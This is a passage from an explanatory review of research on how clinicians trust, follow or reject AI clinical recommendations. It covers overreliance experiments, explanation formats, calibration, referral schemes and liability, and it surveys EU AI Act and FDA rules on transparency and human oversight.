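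*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment with advice written by a language model. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each saw 21 invented patients, ten with correct recommendations and eleven with deliberately wrong ones. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of 748 (50%). They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct recommendations (16%).

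These percentages don't measure how often participants switched to the AI's answer or resisted it, because the researchers did not record what participants would have decided alone. Someone who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it without the AI. The participants also came from a paid online panel, the researchers did not check their professional licences, and the AI they judged was wrong more often than right. The gap between what participants reported and what they did is more informative than the exact percentages.

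### When wrong advice wins

The dermatologists mostly ignored the AI, but in several other experiments doctors made errors by following AI advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

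| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided readings, so we can't tell how many of those cases the radiologists would have got wrong without advice. Gaube and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because every participant received advice on every X-ray. Each participant received two wrong pieces of advice. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both, and another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% gave the wrong diagnosis both times.

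*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot study of lung cancer detection, compared the same radiologists' X-ray readings with and without AI. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of the abnormal X-rays. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed 21 to 33%, depending on how the researchers presented its results. On normal X-rays, they raised a false alarm 51% of the time without AI and 81 to 86% of the time when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

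These figures give a rough estimate of how often the radiologists resisted wrong advice, assuming it never led them to correct a wrong reading. They kept about 69 to 82% of their correct "abnormal" readings, but only 29 to 40% of their correct "normal" ones. This is probably because they were already unsure about the normal images, as their many unaided false alarms suggest.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans, found that false AI findings mainly affected beginners. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Only nine readers took part, so this is weak evidence that false AI findings don't affect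 experts. It is also hard to reconcile with the mammogram results.

Several differences could explain why the dermatologists resisted the advice when others followed it. The dermatologists had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. They also knew that the AI was wrong about one time in five, whereas the radiologists reading mammograms had just seen it get ten cases out of ten right. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

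AI can also change an expert's confidence without changing her answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they had changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If the resident and the AI are both wrong, this trust makes the resident more confident in a wrong answer.

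### Comparing the pair with its better member

Whether AI advice seems to help depends on the comparison. Strong and colleagues found 87 healthcare studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 76 reported benefits. But as the worked example shows, a doctor with an excellent AI can easily beat a doctor without one and still do worse than the AI alone.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, looked more promising. Pairs tended to beat both members when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This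 may be because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice on it.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues studied the reasons in 2023 by giving radiologists chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history made their diagnoses more accurate, but the AI predictions did not, on average. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement and treated the two as independent evidence, although both were based largely on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

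Language models have produced similar results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, cite a trial by Goh and colleagues in which a chatbot outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning, yet physicians with access to it did no better than those without. They also cite hospitals where patient outcomes did not change because clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement. But only two of the 45 studies they reviewed took place in clinical practice, and 12 used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers controlled.

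Researchers need errors to study overreliance, so they plant many of them in simulated systems. The AI was wrong on 21% of images in the dermatology experiment and on 52% of patients in Choudhury and colleagues' study. Resisting wrong advice therefore matters a lot in these experiments. When a model is rarely wrong, most of the harm comes from people ignoring correct advice, although a single missed cancer can still matter more than several false alarms.

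### What an explanation adds

An explanation is supposed to raise both the switch rate and the resistance rate, by giving a doctor who was wrong a reason to switch and showing a doctor who was right where the AI made a mistake. It could instead make all advice more convincing, which would raise the switch rate but lower the resistance rate. To distinguish these effects, an experiment has to give people the same advice with and without an explanation, and report the results separately for right and wrong advice.

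Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how AI predictions affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital clinicians. Each clinician assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. About half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the AI's predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps, and the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. The heat maps therefore gave clinicians little of the protection from a bad model that a doctor might expect.

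Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report clearer benefits in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in pictures of circuit boards, and 113 radiologists to find lung lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and a random half also saw a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested text explanations instead in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 radiologists 20 published cases. Some of the radiologists also received advice from GPT-4, with one group getting a diagnosis with little or no explanation and another getting a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how people treated right and wrong advice in these experiments.

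| Participants | Explanation added | Followed right advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Heat map | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Radiologists (Senoner and colleagues) | Heat map | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | Written reasoning | 81–90% → 91–94% | 69–75% → 70% |

The ranges in the last row depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. None of the three experiments recorded a first answer to each case, so the percentages include people who would have agreed or disagreed with the AI anyway.

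With heat maps, the factory workers followed more of the right advice and overruled more of the wrong advice, as defenders of explanations would hope. A heat map on a circuit board points to a component, and a worker who knows the product can see at once whether it is missing. The radiologists also followed more of the right advice with a heat map, but they overruled less of the wrong advice. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, still rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. The drop in overruling is uncertain. The AI's published success rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so the drop amounts to about a third of an X-ray per radiologist.

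Spitzer and colleagues credit the written reasoning with helping radiologists catch errors, but their results only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate (80% against 75%), so part of the gain came from better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this, but they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists also overruled wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning.

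The experiment gives stronger evidence against another format. A third group of radiologists saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their own in 63 to 80% of cases, compared with 25 to 31% for radiologists who saw a single diagnosis without a justification. The list may have made the right answer harder to think of when it was missing or further down, even though seeing alternatives seems likely to prompt second thoughts.

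Other studies found that explanations helped little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Less specialised doctors may benefit more, as the title of *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) suggests, but a benefit from correct advice does not show that the same explanations would help them reject wrong advice.

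Jackson and colleagues' review includes 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. This count ignores the size of each study, and small studies often miss real effects, but it is consistent with the individual experiments. Explanations sometimes help, usually by getting people to accept more correct advice. In three of the studies in the review, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice as well.

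### Checking mushrooms against photographs

Some of the most consistent benefits appeared among people with no expertise. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies by Benedikt Leichtmann, Christina Humer and colleagues about picking mushrooms, where a poisonous species can look much like an edible one. Participants saw a photograph of a mushroom and a phone app that listed the species an image network predicted, with the probability and edibility of each. One version of the app also explained the predictions by showing the most similar stored photograph for each species and a Grad-CAM heat map of the image regions that mattered to the prediction.

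In an online study with 410 people, those whose version of the AI included explanations made significantly more correct decisions. A short lesson on how the AI worked made no significant difference. The researchers then built an artificial forest at an arts festival in Linz, where visitors used a tablet to search for model mushrooms. The explanations helped again, this time among 328 visitors. Not all of the effects on self-reported trust reappeared, which is another reason to measure decisions directly.

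The third study tested the parts separately with 501 people online, and the similar photographs helped most. Many festival visitors had said the heat maps were hard to use. This difference makes sense, because people can check the answer by comparing the mushroom's cap and stem with those in a photograph of the predicted species. A heat map only shows which parts of the image the network used. The photographs may therefore have worked as a field guide, and an experienced mushroom picker who already knows what a death cap looks like would probably gain less from them.

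### Comparing reasons with what one already believes

A LIME chart describes the model, not the disease, so a doctor has to judge from her own knowledge whether the model's reasons make sense. She has grounds to accept the advice if the reasons match her beliefs and to reject it if they don't. This works well when her beliefs are right about the case. The table shows what happens in general.

| | Reasons look familiar | Reasons look strange |
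|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | She accepts it, correctly | She rejects it (underreliance) |
| Advice is wrong | She accepts it (overreliance) | She rejects it, correctly |

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 volunteers, mostly with technical jobs, to think aloud while guessing either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what profession a short biography described. The volunteers first answered 16 questions alone, then saw the same questions with the AI's answer and an explanation. For half of the questions, the explanation was a LIME chart. For the other half, it was the two most similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

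The volunteers often checked the AI's predictions against what they already knew. One ignored its prediction about a truck driver because drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Others found a way to make sense of a strange explanation. When the AI predicted "professor" but highlighted medical words, one volunteer decided that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the answer. Volunteers without a strong opinion tended to look for a flaw in the explanation and accept the AI's prediction if they found none.

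Adding up the two tasks gives the following rates.

| | LIME chart | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

Similar cases seem to have helped people resist the AI's advice, partly because they could see when the AI had been wrong about both cases. In 95 cases with LIME charts, the volunteer's first answer and the AI's answer were both right, but in six of these the volunteer then switched to a wrong answer, mainly after disagreeing with a detail of the chart, such as the exact weight of a variable. This never happened in the 88 comparable cases with similar examples.

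The study suggests how prior belief works but does not isolate its effect. The numbers are small, and nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so some of the overreliance may come from the advice alone. The volunteers' comments could also be justifications they thought of after deciding.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) tested one part of the mechanism directly in *Explaining the Unexplainable*. They gave 162 people eight classification tasks that were hard to check, with suggestions from a supposed AI that answered at random and was right half the time. Some participants also saw an explanation written to support whichever answer the system gave. These participants switched to the system's answer more often than the others, felt more confident and reported more trust. The explanations contained no information about whether an answer was right, so their plausibility must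 have caused the extra reliance. But the experiment did not vary whether the explanations matched what each participant already believed.

The third mushroom study came closer to that. The researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the prediction, and concerning ones, such as a heat map that highlighted only the background. The similar photographs were especially helpful when a reassuring explanation came with a correct prediction or a concerning one with a wrong prediction. But the researchers did the sorting themselves, and the mushrooms in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

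The most direct evidence that people reject unfamiliar but correct reasons comes from Qu and colleagues' experiment, in which people without help could not identify the sentiment that words such as "problems" predicted. But those participants only judged words and did not have to act on advice. In experiments with doctors, Jabbour, Senoner and Spitzer, each with colleagues, compared different amounts or kinds of explanation, but did not first ask each doctor which reasons she would find convincing. Their results are compatible with doctors rejecting unfamiliar but correct reasons, but don't test whether they do. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning behind it was faulty as when it was sound, which suggests that some of them judged the diagnosis itself and paid little attention to the reasons.

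Prior belief can also protect patients, as when doctors distrusted the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. But the oncologist learns little about whether a relapse score is right by recognising the genes behind it. Suppose she accepts the AI's answer in a disagreement only when the genes look familiar, and they look familiar half the time whether the AI is right or wrong. Her switch and resistance rates are then both 50%, and her accuracy is 85%, the same as if she had settled each disagreement by tossing a coin.

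To test directly whether prior belief drives reliance, researchers could first ask oncologists which genes they expect to matter. They would then pair right and wrong scores at random with familiar and unfamiliar genes. If it does, unfamiliar genes should lower the switch rate and familiar ones should lower the resistance rate.

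## Presenting an unexpected result so that an expert can judge it

Besides explaining a surprising score, a hospital can show the oncologist how uncertain the score is, how well the model has performed on similar patients, or what a colleague thinks. The design of these aids affects whether they help. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 53 healthcare studies dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty; 38 reported benefits, but 22 found that some formats added mental effort or encouraged overreliance.

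### Showing confidence for each case

The relapse score shows the model's confidence, but it is useful only if the model is calibrated. To check this, a calibration table groups past patients by score and counts the relapses in each group. The figures below are illustrative.

| Average score in group | Training hospital: relapsed | New hospital: relapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 of 400 (10%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
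| 30% | 88 of 300 (29%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |
| 50% | 77 of 150 (51%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |
| 70% | 69 of 100 (69%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| 90% | 46 of 50 (92%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |

A common summary is the average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by group size:

Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|,

where n_b is the number of patients in group b, N the total, o_b the share who relapsed and p_b the average score. The gap is 0.7 percentage points at the training hospital and 8.5 at the new one, where high scores are too high and low scores too low. An oncologist there should read 70% as something like 55%. Even that is uncertain, because with 60 patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 68%.

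In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration generally got worse as the test data differed more from the training data. Adjusting the predicted probabilities beforehand, using data like the training data, didn't prevent this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped most.

A hospital can recalibrate the scores using its own patients' outcomes, but it has to wait five years for relapse data. It can also flag patients whose measurements look unusual. This may reveal a spoiled sample, but it can't detect the effect of a new drug that halves the relapse rate among patients whose genes look the same as before.

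Accurate confidence figures don't guarantee better decisions. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues asked people to guess strangers' incomes with help from a model. Those who saw its confidence figures relied on the model more when the figures were higher, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate, probably because they had little knowledge to add to its predictions.

Clinicians may still find such displays useful. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model that estimates which of four treatments suits a patient. The model shows each estimate as a violin plot, which is wide where a value is probable and narrow where it isn't. The psychologists said the plots supported their trust because they expect some cases to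 be ambiguous, but they would rely on the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview. The study used synthetic patients and collected opinions, so it can't show whether the plots improved decisions.

### Letting the model pass cases on

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, and refer the case to a person. Suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. Its confidence is high for 600 of them, and it is right for 97% of that group. Its confidence is low for the other 400, and it is right for 79.5% of those. If doctors take over the 400 and get 85% right, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92.2%. If they get only 75% right, it falls to 88.2%. Referral therefore improves accuracy only if doctors do better than the model on its low-confidence cases, many of which are hard for doctors too.

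Breast screening provides the best evidence. In 2022 Christian Leibig and colleagues ran past mammograms through an AI system that, on its own, was less accurate than radiologists. When the system classified only the 63% of cases where its confidence was highest and a radiologist read the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1 point higher than with the radiologist alone.

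A Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång tested a more cautious version, in which people read every image. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in the AI group, two read only those with the highest risk scores and one read the rest. In interim results from about 80,000 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the higher detection rate can't be attributed solely to how it allocated the readings.

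When a system abstains, it can cause problems for patients and staff that a test on stored images doesn't show. Emma Beede and colleagues observed Thai clinics that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, often because the rooms were badly lit. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean another day off work, and nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye.

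### Asking for the expert's judgement first

A judgement-first procedure makes the expert record an answer before seeing the AI's, so that she can't simply adopt it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar measures, delaying the advice and showing it only on request, with 199 people online. Participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut its carbohydrates. Taken together, the measures reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) wrongly describes this as a result about clinicians.

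In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, who also answered first and then rarely changed their answers, fit this pattern. Answering first seems to make experts more likely to keep right and wrong answers alike, so it suits a weak model better than a strong one.

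Karraz and Shahin also hypothesise that doctors treat a missing AI alert as reassurance and search less carefully, and that asking for their judgement first can't help because there is no advice to hold back. They have no data on this yet, and the second claim holds only if the procedure starts when the AI raises an alert. A radiologist who records a reading of every image before seeing any AI output has already searched the images on which the AI found nothing. This takes more time, and an extra minute per image would add an hour for 60 images.

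### Feedback and a track record

Doctors can learn when to rely on a model if they find out which of its answers were right. In 2021 Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found that people without that feedback judged a model by how often its answers matched their own on cases they felt sure about. An oncologist who does this will lose trust in a relapse model because its predictions surprise her.

Feedback can also mislead. If a doctor gives chemotherapy to a patient with a high risk score and the cancer doesn't return, she can't tell whether the drug worked or the score was wrong. A few memorable errors can also put people off using an algorithm. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the algorithm do better.

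A written track record makes single cases less influential. For the oncologist's patient, it might show how accurate the model was on small, slow-growing tumours that had not spread. But the more closely past cases resemble the present one, the fewer there are. If the model was right for 17 of 20 similar patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 64 and 95%. If it was right for 170 of 200, the range would be 79 to 89%. The hospital also has to choose the categories before seeing the results, to avoid chance findings.

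Each version of a model needs its own record. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make a model more accurate on average and still harm its users, because the new version makes mistakes on cases where they had learned to trust the old one.

Experience seems to persuade clinicians more than technical understanding does. Katharine Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians who used a sepsis warning system in American hospitals. The clinicians had come to trust it through their own use, colleagues' endorsements and validation results, although few understood how it worked. The Danish psychologists likewise wanted regular evaluation data. Neither study measured whether this trust matched the model's accuracy.

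### When expert and model disagree

A disagreement can trigger a second, independent check. In the earlier example, the oncologist was right for 80% of patients and the AI for 90%, with independent errors. Among 1,000 such patients, they would disagree on 260, with the AI right on 180 of those and the oncologist on 80. They would agree on the wrong answer for another 20.

Suppose the hospital sends the 260 disputed cases (26%) to a second oncologist, who spends ten minutes on each without seeing either of the earlier answers and makes the final decision.

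| Procedure | Errors per 1,000 patients | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| First oncologist decides | 200 | None |
| AI always decides | 100 | None |
| Second reader, right in 80% of disputed cases | 72 | 43 hours |
| Second reader, right in 65% of disputed cases | 111 | 43 hours |

In the third row, the second reader corrects 144 of the first oncologist's errors and overturns 16 of her right answers. The procedure therefore makes 128 fewer errors than leaving the decision to the first oncologist, and takes about 20 minutes per error avoided. It makes only 28 fewer errors than always following the AI, at about 93 minutes each.

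In the last row, the check does more harm than following the AI would. To do less harm, the second reader has to be right in more than 69% (180/260) of disputed cases. That is hard, because the first oncologist got most of these cases wrong, and a colleague with the same training may get them wrong for the same reason. Another laboratory test on the tumour might be a better check. Rechecking a random 5% of the agreed cases would take about six hours and find only one of the 20 shared errors on average, but it would also show how common such errors are.

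Screening programmes in Europe already use a rule of this type, in which radiologists discuss any mammogram that a reader has flagged. In a 2023 study of 55,581 women in Stockholm, Karin Dembrower and colleagues compared the usual two radiologists with one radiologist and an AI. After the discussion, the usual pair found 250 cancers and the radiologist with AI found 261. These results depended on the discussion because people still decided whom to recall.

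### Answering for the decision

An expert also has to defend her decision to the patient, to colleagues and perhaps in court. Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues spent months with radiologists in three departments of an American hospital, where AI results often contradicted the radiologists' first judgement and came without explanation. Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer used the results consistently. They had developed ways to question a result, such as going back to the image to see what might have led to it. Checking a result this way takes time and works only if there is something for an expert to see.

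Fear of liability can push doctors toward or away from AI advice. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected AI advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants saw doctors who accepted the advice as less liable. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment offered no similar protection. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 73% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. The share fell when jurors learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Both studies measured laypeople's reactions to hypothetical cases rather than real verdicts, but a doctor who expects such reactions has a reason to follow an alert she believes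 is wrong.

Responsibility may partly shift to developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person ask a court to order disclosure of evidence. Strong and colleagues found that studies of AI in healthcare often discuss accountability but rarely test it, so it is unclear how much such rules change what doctors do.

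A doctor with ten minutes for a patient doesn't have time to question a result, look up a track record and call a colleague. But a short record can give her an honest justification that doesn't require her to explain the model. She could say, "I can't tell you why the score is high, but about 70 of every 100 patients with this score relapsed, and a colleague who didn't know the score was worried too."

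### What EU and US rules ask

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions for use must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to overreliance and being able to override them.

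Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and excludes critical infrastructure, which is also on that list.

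A 2026 amendment postponed Articles 13 and 14, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out, but not Article 86.

| Article | Uses listed in Annex III | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (transparency) | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| 14 (human oversight) | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| 86 (explanation) | Since 2 August 2026 | Not covered, unless also listed in Annex III |

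Article 86 is in an awkward position because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), in a later revision, notes that there is no case law on the article yet. The amended text on EUR-Lex also generally exempts high-risk systems in use before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A relapse model sold before August 2028 could therefore be exempt from Articles 13 and 14 for years.

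Existing explanation methods only partly meet these duties. To meet Article 13, a provider could supply SHAP charts, but *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) warns that these are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes accompanying each explanation with a card describing its limits to users. For Article 14, calibration tables and track records are more useful than attributions, because a person who may override a model needs to know when it tends to be wrong.

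Article 86 may require less insight into the model than its title suggests. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* reads it as requiring an explanation of why a person relied on the output, which a hospital or bank can give from its own records. EU data protection law requires more explanation of the system itself when a decision is fully automated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the EU's highest court clarified this requirement in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025, about a person refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that providing a complex formula is not enough, and suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Counterfactuals can show this. But *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which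 also discusses credit scoring, considers explanation-generating methods inadequate for the legal duties and argues for "justifiable AI" instead. This objection is strong because an applicant can learn exactly which change would have reversed a refusal and still not know whether the refusal was fair.

In the United States, the question of whether clinicians can review a recommendation helps to decide which software escapes regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, says that exempt software must let them check the basis of its advice so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The agency recommends that developers do four things:

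- state the intended use, users and patients;
- identify the inputs and the quality of data they require;
- describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation;
- show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data.

Software for urgent decisions fails this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions count as time-critical.

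Most of the list concerns evidence about the model, which a developer can provide even for a black box. The harder requirement is that clinicians should be able to understand what the information means and how the software applied its logic to the patient. A doctor can't use a SHAP chart of 20 unfamiliar genes to check whether those genes should matter. A program that matches a patient's diagnosis to a published guideline can meet this requirement without any attribution method.

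Even a perfect explanation would not exempt the relapse model, because software that analyses medical images, genetic sequences or signals from laboratory tests remains a device under a separate condition. The developer can still sell the model, but under the FDA's rules for devices. In another example from the guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce those rules against a heart-risk calculator that uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. That leniency no longer applies if the developer adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.
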